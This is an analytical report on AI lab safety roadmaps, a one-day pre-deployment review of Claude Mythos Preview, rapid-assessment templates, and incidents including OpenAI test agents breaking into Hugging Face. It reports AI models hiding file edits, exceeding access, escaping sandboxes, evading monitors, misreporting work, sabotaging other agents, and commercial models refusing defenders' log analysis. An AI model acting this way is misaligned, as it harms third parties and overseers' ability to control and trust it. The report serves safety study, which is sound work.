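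Anthropic ran this comparison itself and has not yet published the detailed account it promised. The comparison also covers only biological weapons, while the original goal included chemical ones. Still, it is a useful example of how long-range planning can improve rapid response. A lab that can attack its own filters in two days can do so after it has a new model and before it releases it. Attackers with similar tools may be able to attack the filters just as quickly.

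The late goal was the first phase of the isolated research environment, which was meant to show Anthropic what its work would look like, and how much slower it would be, under extreme security. On May 5, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved the date to September 30 so that the same people could speed up the general security work due in July 2027. It argued that this would do more for safety, and it may well have been right. The company says it tries to avoid making its goals less ambitious simply because it can't execute them, and a change of priorities is consistent with that. But the notice on its website would look the same if the team had simply been running late, so outsiders have to take the company's word for the reason.

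By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure the lost productivity and had listed the controls it would need. It had done little on physical security, which was part of the original description. The project seems to have made the company more optimistic about isolated networks. In May it had doubted that they were feasible within a year or two, but in October it planned to start running some finished models in isolated environments soon.

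The other moonshot is a way to check that an output came from a particular set of model weights. If intruders altered a model after training, or swapped it for another, the check should reveal it. Anthropic built a working prototype and now signs all text passing to and from its models internally. The signing has caught one rare, harmless fault.

A company can meet a safety target without outsiders learning much, as Anthropic did with its data-retention goal. Anthropic has agreed to store no data from some customers, which makes misuse harder to detect. It promised an internal report on this problem, finished it three days early, and then had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that there would be none. It chose not to set one. It said that a major project to improve data retention for certain future models was under way, and that other internal processes would keep it moving. That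 may be true, but the project now has no public date.

Anthropic had its most mixed result on the goal for Claude's Constitution, the document that describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. It kept the public version up to date, assessed its models against it, and used interpretability in those assessments. It also checked samples of its training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It did less red-teaming of its alignment arguments than it had intended. In these exercises, researchers deliberately train models to misbehave and see whether the company's tests catch them.

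Anthropic's confidence ratings were a poor predictor in this case. It did the interpretability work despite being only moderately confident about it, but fell short on the rest of the alignment assessments, where its confidence had been high. It had warned, however, that thorough red-teaming would take more than it had done by then.

The July rewording made the Constitution goal slightly easier to meet, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The company had promised to update the public version within 90 days of a relevant internal change. The 90 days now start later, when it deploys a model trained on the changed version.

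The roadmap's alignment section has contained no dated goals since October 19. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which alignment goals are most effective. The gap isn't so surprising, since engineers know how to build security and monitoring systems, which makes it easier to set dates for them. But it is uncomfortable in a plan for dealing with much more capable models.

The October additions are partly a response to growth. Anthropic is building its own data centres, so it expanded the general hardening work to cover their physical security and the security of the machines it runs directly. It also set two policy goals. The first is to propose how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. The second is to either publish a proposal on how governments could target the speed of AI development itself or explain why it decided against one.

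### Did the roadmap keep up with automated research?

Anthropic expected to meet most of its goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. It thought it plausible that AI could do this as soon as early 2027.

In its policy, Anthropic turns this into a threshold for AI research, which it can reach in either of two ways. The first is if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and likely that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

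Double the rate means two years of progress in one year. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double the rate would bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. So it was relying on a forecast of acceleration. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, states that the model does not seem close to replacing the research staff. Anthropic did not think that Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold by either route,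 though it was uncertain. The two documents are compatible, since the system card is about a single model and the offering document is about where the company's research is going.

One good reason to act on expectations is that benchmarks reveal an acceleration late. Anthropic had warned investors on October 26 that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened to it. But outsiders can't check the company's forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

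Models may also have crossed the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the Risk Report, while the public version gave only "less than a factor of 2". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations, however, lean towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

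Anthropic roughly did what its roadmap expected if the threshold came in November, but was well behind if it came in July. The company had expected to have mostly finished six pieces of work by the threshold: the moonshots, automated red-teaming, automated attack investigations, policy proposals, "eyes on everything", and systematic alignment audits. In mid-July it had completed only the policy proposals, although it was already doing some of the audits. By November 10 it had also finished the red-teaming system and the moonshot prototypes, and the audits were routine.

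The unfinished work is a problem even on the later date. Anthropic told investors that as Claude does more of the research, the company may lose sight of some of its own processes, until no person or group can easily understand and control them. The part of the plan meant to prevent this, "Eyes on everything", has a target date of January 1, 2027, more than seven weeks after the announcement. In February, when the danger was expected in early 2027 at the soonest, that deadline looked early enough but left almost no margin for error in the forecast. Anthropic may still finish before the models it has in mind exist, but only the company is in a position to know.

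Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was not on the roadmap. It gives Anthropic more time to protect its products but does less about automated research, which takes place inside the company.

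### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to publish anything comparable to Anthropic's roadmap. Their safety frameworks don't set deadlines for building each protection. DeepMind did give one date in its first framework, in May 2024, when it said it aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. It published a revised version in February 2025. Its April 2025 paper on its technical approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence sets out a research agenda without a timetable.

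In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI did not publish a matching timetable for the safety work that such a system would need.

None of this proves that Anthropic does more long-range safety work than OpenAI or DeepMind, which may have detailed internal schedules. But the public can find out that Anthropic delayed a security project from May to September, and can't find out whether the other two did something similar. GovAI hopes that other companies will publish roadmaps too. They have some reason not to, because publishing their dates would make any delays public.

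### Do public goals make departments cooperate?

Anthropic publishes the goals in its roadmap mainly to get departments with other priorities to cooperate, but the incentive is fairly mild. If the company misses a goal, Karnofsky expects it to be embarrassed, its leaders annoyed, and the miss to show up in performance reviews. He concedes that this is weaker than a threat to stop training new models, and calls the roadmap's effect an open question. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the company broke promises people had relied on, but also expects the roadmap to have some influence on what it does.

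The results so far don't test the argument very well. A small group could probably have written the data-retention report, built the red-teaming system, or drafted the policy proposals without much help from other departments. The signing of internal model traffic is the best evidence for the argument, since it affected systems across the company. The goals that need the most cooperation, "eyes on everything" and the general security work, are still unfinished. It is also impossible to know what would have happened without the roadmap. Anthropic had good reasons to want a fast way of finding jailbreaks whether or not it had announced one.

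Two of the changes suggest that a public date matters less than the theory implies. In May, Anthropic put people on the general security work, due in fourteen months, rather than on the isolated environment, due in ten days. If publishing deadlines were the main influence on priorities, one would expect the nearer deadline to take precedence. And when Anthropic declined to set a new data-retention goal, it said that internal processes would be enough without one. Both decisions may have been sensible, but in both cases the company relied on its managers' judgement of what was important, which it could have done with a private plan.

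GovAI objects that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The record partly supports this objection. Anthropic decided that it had "broadly" achieved the isolated environment without most of the physical security, and that its policy framework met the goal of a roadmap for governments. It also retired the Constitution goal instead of marking it as missed.

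But a company that only wanted to look good would have left out much of what Anthropic put in its archive. Anthropic admits there to the missing physical security and the thin red-teaming, and it keeps the old wording of each goal next to the new, so readers can see that the July change made the Constitution goal easier. All full-time employees can read an unredacted version of the roadmap and would notice a false claim about their own work. Anthropic's policy also requires it to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals in its regular risk reports.

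More outside checking may follow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for independent evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. They could judge whether the "eyes on everything" system covers everything, but Anthropic has not yet said that they will grade the roadmap.

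Anthropic's policy also requires a full outside review whenever a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The November announcement does not clearly trigger this requirement, because it concerned future models and the company did not think Mythos 5.2 had passed the threshold. As of December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

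Outside graders would help judge whether Anthropic met its goals, but Superalignment failed earlier, when its researchers could not get the computing power for their work. Anthropic's roadmap includes dates and results but no commitment of staff, money or computing power. GovAI suggests that Anthropic commit to a minimum of staffing or investment for each goal. Anthropic would also have to publish what it actually spent, because OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in 2023 and outsiders could not see that OpenAI was falling short.

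## What can a rapid impact assessment find in a day?

Even with a good roadmap, a lab has to decide what to do when a new model is stronger than expected and its staff want to use it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself one day to make this decision about Claude Mythos Preview. A day is long enough to catch frequent misbehaviour or show that a model has a dangerous ability, but too short to rule out behaviour that appears once in many thousands of tasks, which is the kind that later caused problems.

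### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff use a new snapshot, including in Claude Code, as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a model edits files and runs commands with little supervision. Anthropic thought such early access too risky for Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had grown so much during training. The company worried that a misaligned model could damage its internal systems from the inside.

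The company held the model back for a day, giving access only to a small group of testers, while a team ran about a dozen checks in parallel. In one check, an AI investigator put the model into invented situations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The team repeated this check while suppressing the model's internal signs that it suspected a test, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

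Other checks tested whether the model could get around safeguards and whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and measured how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. The team also replayed the week of real coding requests and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training.

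The team combined its findings into a single recommendation to go ahead. Research leaders reviewed it, and Anthropic then lifted the block. In its account, Anthropic does not name the person who made the final decision or say what result would have led to a longer hold. When a team runs a dozen checks, a few will nearly always look worrying, and it is hard to judge fairly in the last hours before a deadline which are serious enough to stop for.

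### What the team found and what it missed

The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued misaligned goals of its own. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test, the team gave it malicious instructions that the user could not see, and it told the user about them.

Less reassuringly, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also reason further without writing anything down, which makes it more plausible that a model could make plans that staff cannot read. It sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or knowingly submitted wrong proofs. The team thought these faults were harder to spot than in earlier models, but still detectable.

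Once staff had the model, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. The model searched the memory of running programs for credentials, and in several cases got into resources that the company had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped every user's evaluations of that kind. It put one employee's internal material on a public web page. After finding a way to edit files it had no permission to change, it kept the edits out of the change history. In a later test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

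Anthropic admits that it did not know about this level of risk when it first gave the model to its staff. It judges that the risk was ultimately manageable but calls the surprise a concerning precedent.

There had been a clue in training, when the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of all episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behaviour before the internal release, but could not tell how it would carry over to real work. Tests of the model's inclinations were also misleading. Every version of Mythos Preview looked safer than Opus 4.6 on these tests, and in one sense it was, because it misbehaved less often. The extra danger came from how much it could do when it did misbehave, and from staff trusting it with harder work and less supervision.

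In a retrospective, Anthropic gave several reasons for missing the worst behaviour. The company was most concerned about long sessions in which the model works by itself, but the AI investigator is bad at simulating very long ones convincingly. Much of the behaviour was also rare, so the team would have needed many more sessions to see it. Limiting access to a few testers made the day safer but exposed the model to fewer kinds of work. Under the deadline, people focused on the most blatant failures. Because the team had not rehearsed, any fault in a test used up part of the 24 hours.

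The last of these is easy to fix, since a lab can rehearse on any snapshot it already has. The small test group is a dilemma, because varied work brings out odd behaviour but also makes a wide release risky. Replaying old requests only partly solves this. Staff presumably wrote those requests with older models in mind, and Anthropic attributes much of the later risk to new uses that Mythos Preview's abilities made possible.

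### How rare a failure can a day of testing catch?

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* trials is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Anthropic's standard automated audit runs 2,300 sessions on each model. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the testers have about a 21 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^2300). Three days of testing at 2,300 sessions a day would give them 6,900 sessions and a 50 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, they need about 30,000 sessions.

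| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 3,000,000 |

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 2,300 trials, that limit is roughly 1 in 770. If a lab's staff then gave the model 100,000 tasks in the first week, a failure rate just under the limit would mean about 130 failures.

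This arithmetic shows the size of the problem, but we can't use it to work out what the February review should have caught. Anthropic has not published how many sessions the team ran in those 24 hours, and its published rates use different units from its tests. It saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single responses) and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts (records of whole sessions). Its training figures count episodes. One audit session can contain dozens of conversations, and in all of them the investigator is trying to provoke the model. A session may be as likely as hundreds of ordinary tasks to turn up some kinds of misbehaviour, and may have no chance of turning up others.

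A lab can also improve its odds of finding a rare behaviour without running more trials, by starting each test when misbehaviour is especially likely, such as just after the model has hit a permission error. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary tasks might then occur once in 100 tests, and 300 tests would probably be enough to find it. Anthropic did something similar in its later audit of Mythos Preview. It continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or early versions of Mythos Preview had acted recklessly, and gave the model real tools on isolated computers. The company warns that a new model would look safer than it is if it were just as reckless but in different situations.

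If no test recreates the conditions for a behaviour, *p* is zero and extra trials will not reveal it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the behaviour. Its monitoring of models in use flagged it, but such monitoring helps only once a model is in use.

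Testers can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks a bad tendency. One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but a thousand honest answers do not prove that it never lies. A day of testing can therefore give a lab good grounds for withholding a model, but only weak grounds for releasing it to everyone. Quick tests are also poor at proving that an ability is absent. METR ran Mythos 5, Anthropic's next Mythos model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. According to Anthropic, the tasks were not hard enough for METR to establish one. METR judged the model likely unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident answer would take more time, tests and information.

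### What changed for later models

In April 2026, Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the coding tools its staff use. The system card for Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on such a review, so outsiders cannot easily compare a second review with the first.

Much of the evidence in that card comes from pilot use. Staff worked with early snapshots, and AI monitors later read most of the internal traffic. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. It also found that a faulty setup had sometimes put several agents working on maths problems into the same workspace, where they began killing each other's processes. Some disguised their own processes or launched decoys to protect themselves. Few testers would have thought to look for this, and testing a single copy of the model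 would not have revealed it.

The *Alignment Risk Update* gives the main argument for relying on pilot use, which is that the work is real, so a model's suspicion that it is being tested cannot distort the result. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. But ordinary work is less varied and less hostile than a good audit, and staff learn about an incident from monitoring only after it has happened.

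Outside commentators Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, arguing that testing before deployment can no longer be the centre of control. They want labs to release models in stages instead, monitor them in use, handle incidents properly and regularly renew each model's authorisation. The February case is evidence for their view, since the worst behaviour appeared only in use. But even in a staged release, somebody has to decide who gets the model first and which systems it can access. A one-day check is much better suited to that decision than to judging whether a model is safe.

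Monitoring only helps if people look at the results. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and later explained that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic did not notice these incidents, in which models with unintended internet access hacked real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic has since introduced more thorough monitoring, hardened its test environments, and set conditions for outside partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These changes would make a future one-day review safer to run, but no better at finding rare behaviour.

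The check before internal use may also matter more than it did in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos and does not plan to release it. A model that is never released has no launch date that would require a second check. Anthropic's risk reports cover such models, but thezvi notes that the August report described the situation as of July 15.

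### Rapid assessment in public health and disaster relief

Health agencies and aid organisations have been making urgent assessments for much longer than AI labs, and their routines are more settled.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, an EU agency, aims to assess a new outbreak within 24 to 48 hours. Its 2011 guidance tells staff to do much of the work before any outbreak, such as preparing literature searches and lists of experts to call. When one occurs, they answer set questions about how likely people are to catch the disease and how serious the consequences would be. They then rate the risk and, separately, the quality of the evidence. A health minister should react differently to a low risk rating based on good evidence than to one based on three early case reports.

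The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a similar method, assessing the hazard, who is exposed to it, and the context, such as how well local hospitals can cope. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, add deadlines. A government must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours by asking four questions: whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread across borders, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government has 24 hours to notify WHO. Because the questions are fixed, officials can't choose more convenient ones after seeing the data.

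After a sudden disaster, UN agencies and their partners can carry out a joint initial rapid assessment, known as MIRA. They aim to produce a first analysis within about 72 hours, mostly from existing data, and a fuller report with findings from field visits within about two weeks. Detailed surveys of needs such as food, water and health come later. The field teams choose sites that cover different kinds of affected places, and do not claim that the results are statistically representative.

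All three bodies expect to revise their first answer, and they need to. In mid-February 2020, ECDC rated the risk of the new coronavirus to people in the EU as low. By early March, after a large outbreak in northern Italy, it had raised the rating to moderate to high. Regular updates let the agency revise its rating but did not provide an earlier warning. These routines make a quick judgement clearer and easier to correct, but there is much less evidence that they make it more accurate.

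Labs are worse off than health agencies in some respects. An epidemiologist can usually compare a new virus with its relatives, and doesn't have to worry that it will behave better if it detects that it is being studied, as an AI model might. But an outbreak keeps spreading while ECDC writes its report, whereas a lab can keep its model locked until it has an answer. A lab therefore sets its own 24-hour deadline, and can extend it by another day if it isn't satisfied with the findings.

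### A one-page template for a lab

A lab could borrow the fixed questions, the separate confidence rating and the scheduled revision, and add what Anthropic learned in February. One page is enough, since leaders have to read it quickly and the team has to write it at the end of a long day.

The template below includes one question that the health agencies have no equivalent for: which protections depend on the model lacking the new ability? A capability jump often does damage by making useless a safeguard that worked well a month earlier. The template also has a place to list the checks that the team did not run. In February, an entry there reading "few long sessions" would have shown Anthropic's leaders where to watch first.

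The example in the right-hand column is invented. A lab requires a person to approve every change its models make to important systems. In a routine test, volunteers play the approvers and receive a request from the model to accept a change that breaks a rule. With the previous model, 2 of 40 volunteers accepted. The lab expected about 4 to accept with the new model, but 12 do.

| Field | What the team writes | Invented example |
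|---|---|---|
| Decision | One question, a deadline and the name of the person who decides | May engineers use the model in coding tools from 9 a.m. tomorrow? The head of research decides. |
| What changed | The result, what the lab expected, and how the team measured it | 9 of 40 approvers accepted a bad change. The first count was 12, but 3 had asked for corrections. Expected: about 4. |
| Protections affected | Safeguards that work only if the model lacks this ability | Human approval. Approvers mostly read the model's own explanation of a change. |
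| Exposure | What the model can reach before the next revision, and which harm nobody can undo | 600 engineers' projects. The lab can reverse a bad change but not a leak of customer data. |
| Checks run and not run | Number of trials, longest session, known gaps | 40 approvals; 3,000 replayed requests with no attempt to mislead anyone; longest session 5 hours. Not run: several copies together, contact over several days. |
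| What the checks could miss | The 3/*n* limit, in the units of the test | Unprompted attempts to mislead could still occur in up to 1 in 1,000 requests. |
| Risk and confidence | Two separate ratings, with any dissent | Risk moderate, confidence low. One member of the team would keep the model locked. |
| Recommendation | Go ahead, go ahead with limits, or hold | Go ahead with limits. The model may not contact approvers, and a second engineer judges each change without its explanation. |
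| Expiry | When the permission lapses, and what would end it sooner | After 72 hours, or as soon as the model misleads anyone in real work. |

With only 40 volunteers, the true acceptance rate could be from about 12 to 38 percent, so the team is right to report low confidence. It can still act on the result, because even a 12 percent acceptance rate would let through too many bad changes for a safeguard that the lab relies on every day.

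The correction from 12 to 9 is there because quick measurements are often slightly wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one had been running on different types of processor. When the company repeated the test on a single type, Mythos Preview's result rose from 42 times to 61 times. Summaries can contain errors too. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card gave the alignment risk as "low" when the relevant section gave it as "very low", and Anthropic corrected the error 16 days after publication. Somebody who did not run the checks should therefore compare the page with the raw findings before it goes to the decision-maker.

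Anthropic has tried giving a job like this to an AI, asking Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment section for Mythos 5 with the company's internal discussions. The model called the draft fair and accurate, but wrote as though it were assessing itself. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable, but slightly more favourable than the model's own list of concerns justified. A sceptical colleague from another team seems a better choice for a decision about whether to unlock a model.

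The expiry date is the part a busy lab is most likely to resist, because engineers lose the model if nobody renews the permission. But when a permission has no end date, the team has to win an argument to get a second look, and by then people have built their work around the model. Renewal can also become a formality. One way to prevent this is to require at least one check from the "not run" list before each renewal.

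In the invented case, the team spends the 72 hours on the approval process. It runs 80 more trials in which the approvers see the proposed change but not the model's explanation, and they accept a bad change only twice. The lab permanently removes the explanation from the approval form and lets the model submit requests again. It still does not know how approvers would do after months of working alongside a very persuasive model. Testing that would take months, so the team adds it to the roadmap with a target date.

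## How have labs responded to real surprises?

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to make decisions like these under pressure, and enough is public about four episodes between May 2025 and November 2026 to reconstruct them. The labs generally moved quickly where they had already built what they needed. But in the most serious episode, an alarm went off at OpenAI two weeks before the damage, and staff investigated it and let the test continue.

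### May 2025: safeguards before proof

The first warning came when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The model was well below the company's capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such a weapon. But it had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its models to be near or past the threshold soon. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the launch to put its next top model under its third level of protection, ASL-3, even if it had not yet established that the model needed that level. Under the policy then in force, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions.

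The next top model was Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic announced the stronger protections on May 22, 2025, about three months after the warning (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Opus 4 had done clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

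Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the activation as erring on the side of caution, which the company's policy allowed. But by the company's own summary, the policy also required stronger protections for any model not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. The Opus 4 results did not show this, so Anthropic had little choice. The real precaution was starting work on the safeguards earlier, when no rule required it. Otherwise, Anthropic would probably have had a finished model in May without the safeguards needed to release it.

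Three months was enough only because much of the work had already been done. The classifiers came out of research that Anthropic had already published, and it had first invited outsiders to attack such filters in 2024. Before the launch, it ran another bounty in which outsiders attacked the new classifiers while they were protecting 3.7 Sonnet, so they could look for weaknesses while the model behind the filter was still fairly harmless. Anthropic had also worked out how to patch a new jailbreak within days to weeks by having an AI write many variants of the attack and training the classifier on them. It also had more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights.

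Anthropic improvised very little, but some of the work was unfinished. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and the limits on how fast data could leave the network were preliminary. The bounty and other tests had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company reported effective fixes for them.

Critics focused more on the wording. In the discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked how the company distinguishes a model that has reached the third level from one that it only treats as having reached it. The question is fair because a lab that never declares a threshold crossed may also avoid the steps that crossing it was supposed to trigger. The distinction didn't affect the safeguards, since Opus 4 got them either way.

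### February to April 2026: Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In 2025, Anthropic had known for months which danger to prepare for. With Claude Mythos Preview, the danger was hacking, and Anthropic could have sold the model without violating its safety framework.

The warning came from tests during and after the first internal use on February 24. By April 7, Anthropic's leadership had decided against a general release and had arranged for a group of organisations to use the model for cyber defence, under the name Project Glasswing. This was meant to give the software industry time to fix flaws in its products before models with similar abilities became common. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote the same day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old,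 according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

Besides $100 million in credits for free use of the model, Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security groups. The second sum is small by comparison, but somebody has to check the reports and write the fixes, and many open-source projects have few people to do it.

Anthropic already had part of what it needed. In 2025 it had built a system to vet organisations and exempt them from certain filters for legitimate work in biology and similar fields. It took the same approach with the Glasswing partners. According to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the system card, classifiers monitored the partners' use for misuse but did not block anything.

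The consortium looks much more improvised. The roadmap that Anthropic had published in February included no programme of this kind among its dated goals. Publishing a full account of a model that nobody could buy was also new for the company. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model card was 244 pages long and that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release.

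Some people suspected that the restriction was a sales trick. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit thread that asked whether it was hype or marketing, where commenters recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 but at first withheld on safety grounds. Others wondered whether the model was too expensive to sell widely. Outsiders can't rule out mixed motives, and the restriction did bring attention. But AISI's tests and Epoch AI's comparison later confirmed that the ability was real, and a company that only wanted publicity could have released the model widely and earned revenue as well.

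The restriction protected the public but not Anthropic's own systems, where staff had been using the model since February and where the worst incidents took place. It also gave defenders a head start of only about two months, because in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the first public model in the Mythos class. Two months is enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, but probably not hospital equipment or old industrial machines, whose owners may install updates once a year.

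### July 2026: the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. The company had switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on sealed virtual computers to contain them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible by accident.

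Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software. They then used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board and 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. They already had the hidden strings but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

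OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, a team saw an agent use the message board and saw forbidden internet access | Nothing that stopped the activity |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
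| July 4–5 | The shared service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, closed the known route and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown AI agent | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | Another security alert, about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the test runs that day |
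| July 20–21 | Credentials in the agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test completely, and went public |
| July 23–25 | | Shut down the research model and its relatives, and locked away the weights |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI responded quickly to the July 19 alert and began stopping the runs that day, but this was 22 days after the first alert and almost eight weeks after a team had seen the first signs.

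The June 27 decision is understandable, though harder to defend, because ExploitGym's tasks require models to hack, so traffic that looked like hacking was to be expected. On July 5, responders treated the problem as a software fault. They fixed the fault and, as a side effect, wiped the message board, but left the same model running on the same impossible tasks. The agents were back on the internet by July 8, one day after the tests resumed.

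The leaders responsible for incident response also lacked information that others in the company had. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but on July 5 those leaders did not know that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI published two accounts on August 26. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have" done so.

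OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the calculation after studying the incident closely, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be harder to catch.

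An AI system that Hugging Face already used to sort its security alerts detected the intrusion. The company's staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days. But the commercial models they tried first refused to help, because the logs were full of attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one. The attack also spread over a weekend, and the company has since made sure that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

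Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it responded on a large scale. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. But the company didn't find and shut down the last, little-used version of the research model until July 29. It is now building a tool, which would have been useful in June, to find and stop every run of a given test or model at once.

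### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, that it had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The reasons were the break-in and Astra's possible "Critical" rating for hacking.

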